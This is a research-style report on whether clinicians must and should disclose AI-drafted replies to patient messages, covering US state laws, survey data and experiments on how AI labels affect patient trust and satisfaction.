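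This law has no exemption for text that a clinician has reviewed, but it is unclear whether the law applies to such text. The required notice must tell the patient that she "is interacting with" an AI system, and when Dana reads a message that Ellis edited and sent, she is interacting with a model only in a loose sense. *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* (Pierce, 2025), a Texas Medical Association article, describes the duty as covering services in which the patient interacts with AI. The Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use* describes it more broadly, as a duty to disclose the use of AI. Given this uncertainty, a cautious Texas clinic would notify Dana.

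Even then, Dana might learn little about Ellis's reply. In a sample notice from Texas Medical Liability Trust's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, the practice tells patients that it uses "certain artificial intelligence (AI) tools" to help it run efficiently and improve its services. Dana could have read that at her first appointment, years before she wrote about her cough, without realizing it applied to the reply.

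The other Texas law, Senate Bill 1188, has applied since September 2025. It covers practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on "a diagnosis or course of treatment based on a patient's medical record". They must review the records that AI creates and also disclose its use to their patients, whereas in California review removes the duty to disclose. The draft that advised Dana to keep taking lisinopril arguably recommended a course of treatment, and if the model used her record to write it, Ellis would have had to tell her about the AI. Pierce notes that the law does not specify how.

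According to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025), a 2024 Utah law required physicians and other regulated professionals to disclose generative AI in any written or verbal communication. Legislators narrowed it in 2025 to "high-risk" interactions, which involve collecting personal information, such as health data, and giving personalised advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a medical decision. Dana's question and the reply fit that description well. But the duty applies when the person "is interacting with" generative AI, which raises the same doubt as in Texas. The law runs until July 2027.

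Maine restricts the use of AI in mental health care instead of relying on disclosure. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, read its new law as barring mental health professionals from using AI to make therapeutic communications. Manatt Health describes the ban more narrowly, as covering AI that interacts directly with clients or recommends treatment without a professional's review. A Maine therapist who edits an AI draft before sending it to a client would risk breaking the law under the first reading, but probably not under the second. From January 2027, Arizona will require behavioural health professionals to obtain informed consent before providing services that involve AI.

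### What Americans want to know

The public wants more disclosure than California requires. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 72% said it was extremely or very important that a health care provider tell them about using AI in their care (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). Another 16% said it was somewhat important, and 7% said it was not too important or not at all important.

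Pew also asked whether a provider should tell patients about using AI for six particular tasks:

| Task | Should tell | Need not tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysing medical scans | 81% | 10% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% | 11% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% | 25% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% |

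More than half of respondents wanted to be told about AI use even for scheduling, which California excludes from its disclosure requirement. Support for disclosure was higher for tasks closer to medical decisions, so people seem to distinguish between uses of AI. White adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want disclosure for scans, diagnoses and lab results.

Pew did not ask about AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Dana's reply resembles an explanation of lab results, since both give a patient medical information in writing, so the figure might be near 80%. But Pew's list of tasks does not specify whether a clinician checks the AI's work. Some respondents might care less about disclosure if they knew that Ellis had edited the draft, and others might care more if they knew that a model had drafted a message sent in his name.

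Answering yes to such a question also takes no effort, and a respondent can want disclosure in principle but still skip past the label on every message. The survey is good evidence that most Americans think they are owed this information, but it doesn't measure how they would use it.

Many patients do not know whether AI has been used in their care. When asked whether a provider had ever used it, 46% of respondents were not sure, 37% said no and 16% said yes. Some of those who said no may be wrong, since a patient in Dana's position would have no reason to say anything else. People with postgraduate degrees were more likely to say yes than those with a high school diploma or less (25% vs. 11%), but the two groups were about equally likely to be unsure.

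### UC San Diego labels replies that a clinician has reviewed

UC San Diego Health began piloting Epic's drafting tool in April 2023, long before AB 3030 applied. According to UC San Diego Today's *Introducing Dr. Chatbot*, its AI committee carried out an ethics review, and the health system decided to label the messages. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *UC San Diego Health rolls out GPT-4 to EHRs* that the label at the time described a message as "automatically generated and reviewed by a physician".

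By May 2025, UC San Diego had changed the wording of its label. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* gives it as "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name. The new wording makes clear that the physician changed the text and remains responsible for it. Neither version mentions artificial intelligence. California's disclaimer would have to, but UC San Diego can choose its own wording because its reviewed replies are exempt.

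Some committee members doubted that a label was necessary, because clinicians already use other shortcuts when they write, and a mention of AI might worry patients, but the committee chose disclosure. Longhurst, Millen and Tai-Seale (2025), in *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications*, explain that the notice is automated, so a clinician in a hurry does not have to remember to add it. They add that hundreds of other institutions have since adopted the same tool without clear guidelines on disclosure, and ask professional organisations to help write some.

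Becker's Hospital Review quotes supporters of disclosure whose main reason is that AI-assisted replies "may stand out to patients", especially when they differ from a clinician's usual style. Patients who notice might doubt that the replies are authentic and lose trust in the doctor. On this view, a health system is better off telling patients itself than letting them find out.

This argument is weaker for drafts that patients can't recognise. Emory already prompts its model to write in the clinician's voice, and newer models may imitate individual clinicians more closely. Patients could still find out in other ways. UC San Diego Health describes its drafting tool on a public web page, and a health system that didn't label individual messages might do the same. A patient who found such a page could reasonably wonder which of her doctor's past messages a model had helped to write.

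### Arguments about autonomy and power

The ethical case for disclosure applies whether or not patients would find out. Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including the source of a message. They cite other ethicists who base the duty to disclose on respect for patients' autonomy, regardless of how disclosure affects satisfaction.

Knowing the source could change how Dana interprets the message. If she believes Ellis wrote the reply himself, she may reasonably assume that he considered what could go wrong with lisinopril and would have mentioned anything dangerous, so his silence about swelling seems reassuring. If she knows that a model wrote the first version, she has less reason to draw conclusions from what the message leaves out. She might still keep taking the pill, but she would decide with a more accurate idea of how the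 advice was written.

Cavalier and colleagues also argue from the imbalance of power between patients and clinicians. Ellis knows far more than Dana, and she depends on him for her care. Hiding the model from her would add to that imbalance. If the message has no label, she may also assume that Ellis wrote it. In the Duke University survey that Cavalier and colleagues report, people rated unlabelled messages much like messages labelled as human-written, which may mean they assumed a human author unless told otherwise.

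The bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby argues, in Cavalier and colleagues' summary, that mere disclosure will mean little to patients, while an explanation of the technical details, risks and benefits may overwhelm people who trust their clinicians to make the right decisions. UC San Diego's label is open to this objection. Dana would learn from it that a machine generated part of the message, but not whether that part was the greeting or the advice to keep taking the pill. She would not learn what sort of mistake to look for either.

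Patients may not know how to use a label disclosing that AI wrote a message. That is a good reason not to expect much from a label alone, but a weak reason not to tell patients. A patient can have a right to a fact she does not know how to use, just as she can have a right to see a lab result she does not understand. The objection is stronger against a health system that attaches a vague sentence to every message and considers its duty done. Adding a human contact would partly answer the objection, because patients would at least have someone to ask.

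The comparison with other writing aids is a stronger argument against disclosure. Doctors use templates, stored phrases and dictation software without telling patients, and few people would call that deceptive. If Ellis had used a model only to correct his spelling or soften his tone, Dana would learn nothing important about the advice from an AI label.

Dana's draft differs from a template because the model supplied medical content that nobody had checked before. A clinic can write a standard paragraph about lisinopril, have a pharmacist make sure it mentions swelling, and reuse it for years. A model may produce a different paragraph for each patient, so someone has to check each one. Using a model is more like having a nurse draft replies for a doctor to sign, since the nurse also writes new content for each patient. But a nurse is licensed and can be disciplined for dangerous advice, whereas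 the clinician who signs a model's draft is the only professional accountable for it.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the clinician's review achieves. If Ellis had considered every sentence and omission as carefully as if he were writing the reply from scratch, it would be his in the sense that matters to Dana, and a label would add little. California's exemption treats every reviewed message as if it had received that much care. The simulation gives reason to doubt that such careful review is typical, and neither Dana nor the state can tell from the reply whether the review was careful or quick.

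Disclosure also doesn't give patients a choice. In the Pew survey, 63% of adults wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care, and 21% were comfortable with the say they had. By the time Dana reads a label, the model has already processed her message and Ellis has used its draft. To give her a say, the clinic would have to ask her beforehand and switch off drafting for her messages if she declined. Clinicians might lose little time, since they already leave most drafts unused.

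## How a label changes patients' ratings of a message

A health system may worry that patients will like a message less once they learn that AI drafted it. To test this, researchers must separate the effect of the label from the effect of the words, because a model's messages often read differently from a doctor's. They give different readers the same text and change only the label, so some readers see a model's reply under a doctor's name and others see a doctor's reply with an AI label. Researchers can then compare average ratings to measure how much the actual author and the labelled author each affect them.

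### An AI label slightly lowered satisfaction at Duke

Cavalier and colleagues ran the experiment closest to an ordinary portal exchange. In late 2023 they sent surveys to 2,511 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, and 1,455 responded. Nearly all committee members were current or former Duke patients.

Each survey showed a hypothetical patient's message and a reply. The message was a refill request, a question about a drug's side effect (much like Dana's) or a question about a possible cancer on a scan. For each topic, physicians wrote one reply in their usual way and GPT-3.5 generated another, which physicians checked for accuracy and barely changed. Either reply could carry a label naming a human author, a label naming an AI author, or no label, which made 18 combinations across the three topics. Respondents saw each topic once over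 three weeks, with the actual author and label chosen at random, and rated the reply on 5-point scales.

Respondents rated the AI-written replies 0.30 points higher than the physicians' replies for satisfaction (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.37), 0.28 points higher for usefulness, and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt.

The label had a smaller effect, in the opposite direction. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower with an AI label than with a human label (0.05 to 0.22), and 0.09 points lower than with no label (0.01 to 0.17). A drop of 0.13 is equivalent to 13 of every 100 respondents rating their satisfaction one point lower and the rest not changing their answers. Most respondents were satisfied in every condition: 82.0% with a human label, 81.0% with no label and 78.0% with an AI label.

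Based on the last two figures, a clinic that added a label to the AI drafts it now sends unlabelled would have about three fewer satisfied patients in every 100. The confidence interval for the 0.09-point drop almost reaches zero, so the true effect could be negligible, and even the largest drop in the interval is small.

The respondents were not typical patients. They had volunteered to advise the health system, their median age was 57, and about 80% of those with a recorded education level had a college degree. The researchers found no sign that age, education, gender, race or employment changed the results, but they describe that analysis as exploratory.

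### A well-liked text can outweigh the label

The Duke figures also allow a rough comparison between AI replies labelled as AI and physician replies labelled as human. Switching from the physicians' text to the model's raises the rating by 0.30 points, and switching from the human label to the AI label lowers it by 0.13. If the two effects add, the AI replies score 0.17 points higher. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.28, so the advantage is probably real but could be very small.

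This sum is right only if the label has the same effect on both texts. Cavalier and colleagues tested for a difference and did not detect one. This surprised them, because they had expected AI text with a human label to do especially well. But that combination would score highest even if the effects simply add, because it has both the better-liked text and the better-liked label. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the test could easily have missed a 0.1-point difference in the label's effect.

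*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* allows a more direct check because it reports the average rating for each combination of text and label. The researchers took 65 of the Reddit questions that Ayers and colleagues had used, along with the physicians' and ChatGPT's answers. They showed each online participant one question and one answer, asked them to imagine being the patient, and said that the answer came from either a physician or a chatbot.

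In both the Duke and Reddit experiments, the model's answers were longer, which gave it an advantage that has little to do with medicine. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) removed much of this advantage by taking certified professionals' answers to 75 health questions from a collection and having GPT-4 answer the same questions at about the same length. In an online survey, 142 people each read six answers, either all by professionals or all by GPT-4, with different labels. In a laboratory, another 40 people each read 12 answers, from both sources and with both labels. Participants in both studies rated 13 statements about the information, and their trust score was the average of these ratings.

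The table shows the average trust ratings from the three experiments, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Experiment | AI text, human label | AI text, AI label | Human text, human label | Human text, AI label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* | 3.94 | 3.58 | 3.12 | 2.76 |
| Sun and colleagues, survey | 4.07 | 3.87 | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| Sun and colleagues, laboratory | 3.92 | 3.78 | 3.67 | 3.56 |

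In all three experiments, readers trusted the same text less when it had an AI label. With the Reddit answers, the drop was 0.36 points for both the chatbot's text and the physicians', as assumed in the Duke sum. In Sun and colleagues' work, the drop averaged 0.22 points in the survey and 0.13 in the laboratory, and again differed little between the two texts.

The experiments differ on whether AI text labelled as AI scores higher than human text labelled as human. The AI text scored 0.46 points higher with the Reddit answers and 0.11 higher in the laboratory, but 0.14 lower in the survey.

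The quality of the human text probably explains much of this. The Reddit physicians were volunteers answering strangers, and their answers seemed hurried. Student coders who didn't know who had written each answer rated how hurried it seemed on a scale from 1 to 3. The physicians' answers averaged 2.42 and the chatbot's 1.11. A clinician writing to her own patient would probably do better. The Duke physicians wrote as they normally would to patients, and the model's advantage over them was smaller.

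The survey and the laboratory study used the same set of answers, so text quality can't explain their different results. Laboratory participants read answers by both authors, which may have made the model's clearer structure stand out. The reversal could also be due to chance, because the laboratory study had only 40 participants. Participants in both studies were mostly under 35, unlike the older patients in the Duke study.

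Research on emotional support is also divided. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, report four experiments with 556 participants. Readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones even when they knew who had written each reply, and AI replies also outscored those of trained crisis responders. By contrast, PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study of therapy transcripts in which readers who knew the true authors rated the human transcripts much higher for empathy, factual correctness and professionalism.

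A health system deciding whether to use AI drafts can compare openly AI-written replies with its clinicians' own, and the result depends heavily on how well those clinicians write when they are busy. Whether to disclose AI authorship is a separate decision, because the draft is the same either way and only the label's effect matters. The evidence that disclosure is harmless is therefore the small size of the 0.09-point drop, not the 0.17-point advantage.

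### How many readers noticed the label

The 0.36-point drop with the Reddit answers may overstate what would happen in a clinic. The researchers analysed responses from only 1,454 of the 2,484 people they recruited. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check, couldn't summarise the patient's question or couldn't correctly say whether the answer supposedly came from a physician or a chatbot.

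The final sample has 978 people who saw a physician label and 476 who saw a chatbot label. The exclusions may have been very uneven. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to each label, they kept about 79% of the first group and 38% of the second, perhaps because some people missed the chatbot label or didn't believe it. The imbalance is harmless if the researchers instead assigned more people to the physician label from the start.

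The result describes only people who noticed the label and remembered it. That restriction is reasonable in a psychology experiment, since a label can't affect someone who never saw it, but a patient checking her phone to find out whether to stop a pill may skip a line of small print. If half of patients skip the label and it has no effect on them, the average drop across all patients would be half as large. The smaller effect at Duke, where the analysis covered everyone who responded, fits this explanation, though the two experiments differ in other ways.

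### Lower ratings don't rule out automation bias

Cavalier and colleagues also write that their results "suggest patients do not experience automation bias," a conclusion that bears on safety. They add that the results may even show the reverse, since respondents preferred messages they believed came from a clinician.

The results are evidence against a general preference for machine-written text. But automation bias appears only when people accept a machine's errors, and the AI replies in the experiment contained none because physicians had checked them all for accuracy. Respondents also rated only how satisfied they were with a reply, and were not asked to find mistakes or say what they would do next.

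An AI label could lower patients' satisfaction without making them safer. If 100 patients received Dana's reply with the label, they might rate it 3.9 on average instead of 4.0, and all 100 might still keep taking the pill if their lips began to swell. To test for automation bias, researchers would need to show people sound and faulty versions of the same reply, each with and without the label, and ask what they would do. Some researchers have come closer to this test by asking people to rate inaccurate answers.

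Sun and colleagues collected some evidence on how carefully people read. One survey participant wrote that an AI label made them "view the information more critically". In the laboratory, eye tracking showed in direct comparisons that participants' eyes stopped more often on the text of an answer when it had an AI label. However, a regression on the same data, corrected for the number of tests, showed no clear effect of the label on this measure. Even if the effect is real, it doesn't mean that participants were more likely to notice mistakes, since they might have looked more often only because they were unsure how to rate the answer.

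### A larger drop for an "AI nurse"

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) found a larger effect in a July 2025 survey experiment with 1,502 US adults. Participants read conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. The adviser was "Nurse Dobson", a licensed nurse replying through a patient portal; an "AI nurse" trained on medical data; or ChatGPT.

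On a 5-point scale, participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53 on average, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The difference between the two AI advisers could be due to chance, so describing the AI as a specialist did not detectably make its advice more credible. This is discouraging for health systems that hope to reassure patients by telling them a tool was built for medicine.

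The drop of 0.32 to 0.40 points is about three times the 0.13 that Cavalier and colleagues found between human and AI labels. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

- The rating question in the newer experiment repeated the adviser's name, so participants thought about the source just as they answered.
- Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who couldn't identify the source.
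- They asked about credibility, while the Duke survey asked about satisfaction. A reader can be pleased to get a clear, kind reply and still have doubts about who wrote it.
- They presented the AI as the adviser, in place of the nurse, whereas the Duke experiment concerned replies to messages that patients send their clinicians.

The two experiments can't show how much each difference matters. The last difference is the most relevant to Ellis's clinic, because he edits the reply and remains responsible for it. In the survey by Sun and colleagues, some participants said they trusted professionals because professionals have "moral and professional obligations" not to misinform people. A label that mentions both the AI and the responsible clinician might keep some of that trust. Duke's respondents ranked roughly this wording highest among several versions. All of the experiments described so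 far used simpler labels that named either a human or an AI.

The drop was smaller when Landrum and colleagues asked whether the fictional person should take the advice. On a 4-point scale, the averages were 3.36 for the human nurse, 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT. The gap between the two nurses was about 5% of the scale's range, compared with 10% on the credibility scale. Participants were advising a fictional person, though, and might choose differently for themselves.

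The content of the advice affected its credibility ratings about as much as its source did. For each medical scenario, the researchers wrote one piece of advice that most people would expect and one that was accurate but surprising. Someone with chest discomfort, for example, was told either to get emergency care or, because the details made a heart attack unlikely, to treat acid reflux. The surprising advice scored 0.34 points lower for credibility on average, and this gap was similar for all three advisers. It was 0.48 points for chest discomfort and 0.20 for a question about eggs and cholesterol.

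People who rate advice by whether it sounds right will catch some errors. They will also reject some good advice and miss errors in plausible advice, such as the omission in Dana's reply.

Patients may also differ in ways that the averages don't show. Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism with statements such as "home remedies are often better than those prescribed by a doctor". More sceptical participants tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less benevolent. An AI label might therefore reassure a few patients who distrust doctors. But the correlations were weak (0.18 and −0.13), the analysis was exploratory, and scepticism was not linked to higher ratings for ChatGPT.

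### The drop is similar for serious and routine topics

People say they trust AI less when the medical stakes are higher. In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) asked 392 US adults how far they could trust a chatbot with different tasks. About 80% said they could trust its answers on matters such as appointments and insurance, but only 38% said the same of treatment advice. An AI label might therefore lower patients' ratings of a reply about a possible cancer more than their ratings of a reply about a refill.

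The labelling experiments have not found that the label's effect depends on the topic of the message. At Duke, the effect did not differ significantly between messages about a refill, a side effect and a scan. Sun and colleagues found similar effects for general information, symptoms and treatments. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, the gap between the human nurse and the AI advisers was about the same for chest discomfort as for eggs.

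Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients have not yet formed detailed views about where AI is acceptable. Alternatively, the two kinds of question may lead people to think about different things. Someone asked about chatbots in general may imagine a bad answer about cancer, while someone who reads a sensible one mostly judges that answer.

The Duke experiment by itself is weak evidence on whether the label's effect varies by topic. Each topic has only about a third of the responses, and by a rough calculation the label's effect would have had to differ by about 0.3 points between two topics for the test to detect it reliably. That is more than twice the label's overall effect. The agreement among three differently designed experiments is more persuasive. There is no good evidence yet that a health system could protect patient satisfaction by labelling only routine messages, and people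 in the Pew survey wanted disclosure most for the more medical tasks.

### Labels and sympathy

The largest set of experiments on labels tested emotional support rather than medical advice. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described emotional situations in their lives and received responses that a model had written, labelled as coming from a human or from an AI. They rated the responses as more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as human, and also reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The result held across different models, response lengths and delays.

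The effect came mainly from responses that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them, so a label might affect some parts of a clinical message more than others. In Dana's reply, an AI label could make "I'm sorry about the cough" seem hollow, because the apology means more if Ellis felt it. The label could do this without making patients doubt that lisinopril often causes a cough, which is true whoever writes it. This is a guess, because none of the labelling experiments collected separate ratings for the parts of a message.

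Han and colleagues advise caution in applying these findings to clinical care, because the studies were about emotional support. A person describing a painful situation to a stranger mainly wants understanding, whereas Dana wants to know whether to stop taking a pill and may forgive a cold reply if it is correct. She also has a history with Ellis and will probably see him again, which could weaken the label's effect or make it feel more like a betrayal.

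*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, describes the same two opposing effects as the medical experiments. Readers rate AI-written language as more empathic than human language, but rate a text as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. The review adds that people still prefer to receive empathy from a human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the same preference, and one of its studies involved 196 students. High ratings for AI replies therefore don't show that patients would choose them over a clinician's.

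### Readers can't reliably recognise AI text

Without a label, people often can't tell whether a clinician or a chatbot wrote a message. Nov and colleagues took ten real exchanges from patient records and asked ChatGPT to answer each patient's question at about the same length as the clinician had. They then showed participants one of the two answers to each question. Participants knew that half of the answers came from a chatbot and could earn money by identifying the source correctly. They correctly identified 65.5% of the chatbot's answers and 65.1% of the clinicians', where guessing would give 50%.

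Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, gave a similar task to 252 people in the UK, using replies from Reddit physicians and GPT-3.5. Each participant judged three replies. On average, they got 2.02 right when the topic was back pain and 1.42 when it was diabetes, slightly below the 1.5 expected from guessing.

Living with the condition, or with someone who had it, did not improve participants' judgement. Training didn't help either. It gave half of them feedback on practice examples, with notes on typical signs of AI text such as repetition and redundant wording.

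Participants' explanations suggest that they did badly because many took emotion as a sign of a human author, an assumption that will often be wrong. When commenting on AI-written replies about diabetes, 29 people mentioned emotional qualities, compared with one person for back pain. But in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, the student coders found more reassurance and more recognition of the patient's feelings in the chatbot's answers than in the physicians'. Patients seem to notice the same difference. In one study covered by *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, 64 patients who didn't know the source gave ChatGPT's answers 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and the physicians' answers 2.70.

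Dana's task is harder than the participants' because nobody has told her that the reply might be from a model, and Ellis has edited it. Newer models also write more naturally than those in the experiments, and some health systems instruct them to write in the clinician's voice. Dana's one advantage over the participants is that she may know how Ellis usually writes.

### What readers assume without a label

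The Duke respondents rated unlabelled and human-labelled replies about the same. They may have assumed that a human wrote the unlabelled ones, but Cavalier and colleagues did not ask. Respondents might also have judged the text without thinking about its author. A label would therefore correct a false belief if patients assume that a clinician wrote every word, and would give them new information if they have not thought about it.

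In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, some participants who were told a human had written the response suspected, without prompting, that AI had helped, and they rated it as less empathic and supportive. An unlabelled message might therefore lose some of its appeal simply because patients have heard about AI drafting. But the researchers did not assign suspicion at random, so a response that seemed stilted might have caused both the suspicion and the low rating.

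Researchers disagree about what will happen as AI drafting becomes common. Cavalier and colleagues expect authorship to matter less as patients get used to AI-written messages. Anat Perry, one of the researchers on the nine studies, warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages may stop seeming sincere once people assume that AI wrote all of them.

Both predictions imply a smaller gap between ratings of unlabelled and AI-labelled messages. If patients get used to AI, ratings of labelled messages will rise. If they become suspicious of all messages, ratings of unlabelled messages will fall, and satisfaction would drop even in a health system that left off the label to protect it. Researchers could test which prediction is right by repeating the Duke survey with the same messages and asking the people who saw no label who they thought had written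 the reply.

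## How disclosed AI use changes trust in the clinician

A patient can like a message and still think less of the person who sent it. If Dana's reply had carried an AI label, she might have found the advice about her cough clear but wondered why Ellis hadn't answered her himself. Ratings of labelled messages mostly don't measure this, because they cover the text rather than the clinician.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rae, outside medicine, that separated readers' judgements of a text from their judgements of its writer. Readers trusted the quality of a text about equally with or without a label disclosing AI use, but they thought the writers of labelled texts were less qualified and had put in less effort. A health system that surveyed patients only about their messages could miss similar damage to their trust in the clinician. That damage might appear months later, when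 Ellis recommends something unpleasant and Dana has to decide how much to trust his judgement.

### Doctors who advertise their use of AI

In January 2025, Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,276 US adults a fictional advertisement for a family doctor for their paper *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One group's advertisement didn't mention AI, while three other groups saw a similar one stating that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. AusDoc's *Patients dislike GPs advertising their AI use, JAMA research suggests* quotes the administrative version: "We use innovative AI tools to make your appointment less bureaucratic."

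Participants then rated the doctor on 5-point scales:

| Average rating | No mention of AI | AI for administration | AI for diagnosis | AI for treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

All three kinds of AI use lowered all four ratings, and the differences among the three could be due to chance. People rated a doctor who used AI only for paperwork 0.22 points lower on trustworthiness, a small effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. By a rough calculation, if we picked one person at random from the group that saw no mention of AI and one from the paperwork group, the first would give the doctor the higher trustworthiness rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were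 no effect.

The administrative result is the most awkward for a health system that hopes patients will see drafting as office work, but it doesn't apply directly to a label on a message. A doctor who mentions AI in an advertisement is boasting about it, and some people may dislike the boasting more than the AI. The experiment can't separate these two reactions because it had no advertisement that praised another technology, such as a new ultrasound machine.

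### The penalty looks larger beside a doctor who "never" uses AI

Moritz Reis and Florian Reis studied the effect again with a new team in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026). They call it an "AI-use penalty" and examine whether it depends on the demographics of the doctor and the patient. They recruited 1,200 US adults in November 2025 and analysed the answers of the 1,030 who passed checks on what they had read. Including the others did not change the conclusions.

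Each participant saw three advertisements for family doctors, one White, one Black and one Asian, for 20 seconds each. The advertisements stated that the practice used AI tools for diagnostics and therapy for half of the groups, and that it never did for the other half.

Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent. Participants were also less willing to book an appointment, recommend the doctor or follow the doctor's treatment plan, and more likely to want a second opinion. The effect sizes, measured as partial eta squared, were 0.04 for warmth, 0.05 for competence, 0.07 for following the treatment plan and 0.03 for seeking a second opinion. Partial eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in answers that the AI statement explains once the other factors are set aside. With two groups of equal size, a value of 0.07 corresponds to a gap of a little over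 half a standard deviation.

This is larger than the gaps in the 2025 experiment, and the choice of comparison probably explains part of the difference. A statement that a doctor never uses AI may attract people who dislike AI, which widens the gap without making the AI-using doctor any less popular. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, show how much the choice of comparison can matter. They gave 1,762 US adults one of four descriptions of a doctor and measured their intention to seek help from that doctor on a scale from 0 to 1. The average intention was 0.63 when the doctor didn't use AI, 0.50 when the description didn't mention AI, 0.34 when the doctor used AI such as ChatGPT moderately, and 0.30 when the doctor used it extensively.

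The gap in trust between a doctor who never uses AI and one who uses it moderately is 0.29, but 0.13 of that comes from the reassurance of being told the doctor never uses it. Ellis's clinic can't honestly say that. It can only say nothing or disclose, so the remaining 0.16 is a better estimate of the effect of disclosing. That is still about two thirds of a point on a 5-point scale, a larger effect than in either version of the 2025 advertisement that mentioned medical uses of AI. Chen and Cui's description named ChatGPT and said the doctor used it to evaluate symptoms and decide on treatments, which may have alarmed people more than the phrase "innovative AI tools".

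The evidence on age is mixed. In the 2026 experiment, the penalty was larger among people under 45 on every measure except the wish for a second opinion. The researchers suggest that younger people know more about AI's limitations, but they hadn't planned this analysis in advance and advise caution. Chen and Cui found a similar aversion at all ages, but a smaller gap in trust among people who often used AI. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) likewise found more favourable views among people who had used AI for their health. Neither study can show that using AI changes people's minds, since people who already like it are more likely to use it.

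### How the clinician uses the AI

Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, tested whether the details of how a doctor uses AI affect trust. They used stories, which were longer than an advertisement and could convey more of those details. In two experiments in Germany, with 489 and 570 participants, people imagined being the patient in four eye examinations. In some versions, software highlighted features in the retinal images. In others, it also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision.

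In the first experiment, participants rated the provider's trustworthiness at 5.33 out of 7 without AI, 5.40 with highlighting, and 4.93 when the software suggested a diagnosis. The difference between the first two ratings could be due to chance. Many participants wrote that they feared the doctor would rely on the suggestion, and some wanted the doctor to reach a conclusion before looking at it.

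The researchers built that idea into the second experiment. In half of the AI versions, the doctor looked at the software's output alongside the images, and in the other half only after making an independent assessment. These are the average ratings, on 7-point scales:

| How the doctor worked | Trustworthiness of the provider | Neglect of the patient's unique circumstances | Willingness to follow the advice |
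| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 5.28 | 2.93 | 5.54 |
| Highlighting, alongside the images | 5.51 | 2.79 | 5.89 |
| Highlighting, after own assessment | 5.51 | 2.89 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, alongside the images | 4.86 | 3.46 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, after own assessment | 5.36 | 3.07 | 5.67 |

Participants trusted the doctor least when the AI's suggested diagnosis arrived together with the images. When the doctor made an assessment first, trust was about as high as it was without AI.

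Ellis worked in the less trusted order. He saw Dana's question with a complete draft answer beneath it, so he could form his own view only by deliberately ignoring the draft. A clinic whose clinicians wrote their replies first and then had software proofread them could truthfully say it used the order participants preferred. But the experiment didn't involve patient messages, and reading a retinal image is quite different from answering a question about a cough.

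The German participants' willingness to follow the advice barely changed. In the first experiment, the differences could all be due to chance. In the second, when the doctor saw the AI's output alongside the images, participants were less willing to follow advice based on a suggested diagnosis than advice based on highlighting, but not detectably less willing than to follow advice given without AI. Willingness to follow an advertised doctor's treatment plan did drop, but people who saw the advertisements were judging a doctor without an actual plan to consider, while the German participants had a worrying test result and a specific recommendation. Schaffernak and colleagues suggest that people may follow such advice as a precaution even when they feel uneasy about how the doctor reached it. They also note that ratings were already high, which leaves less room for differences to appear.

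Dana's situation is closer to the German stories because she has a symptom and an instruction. She might think less of Ellis for using AI but keep taking the pill.

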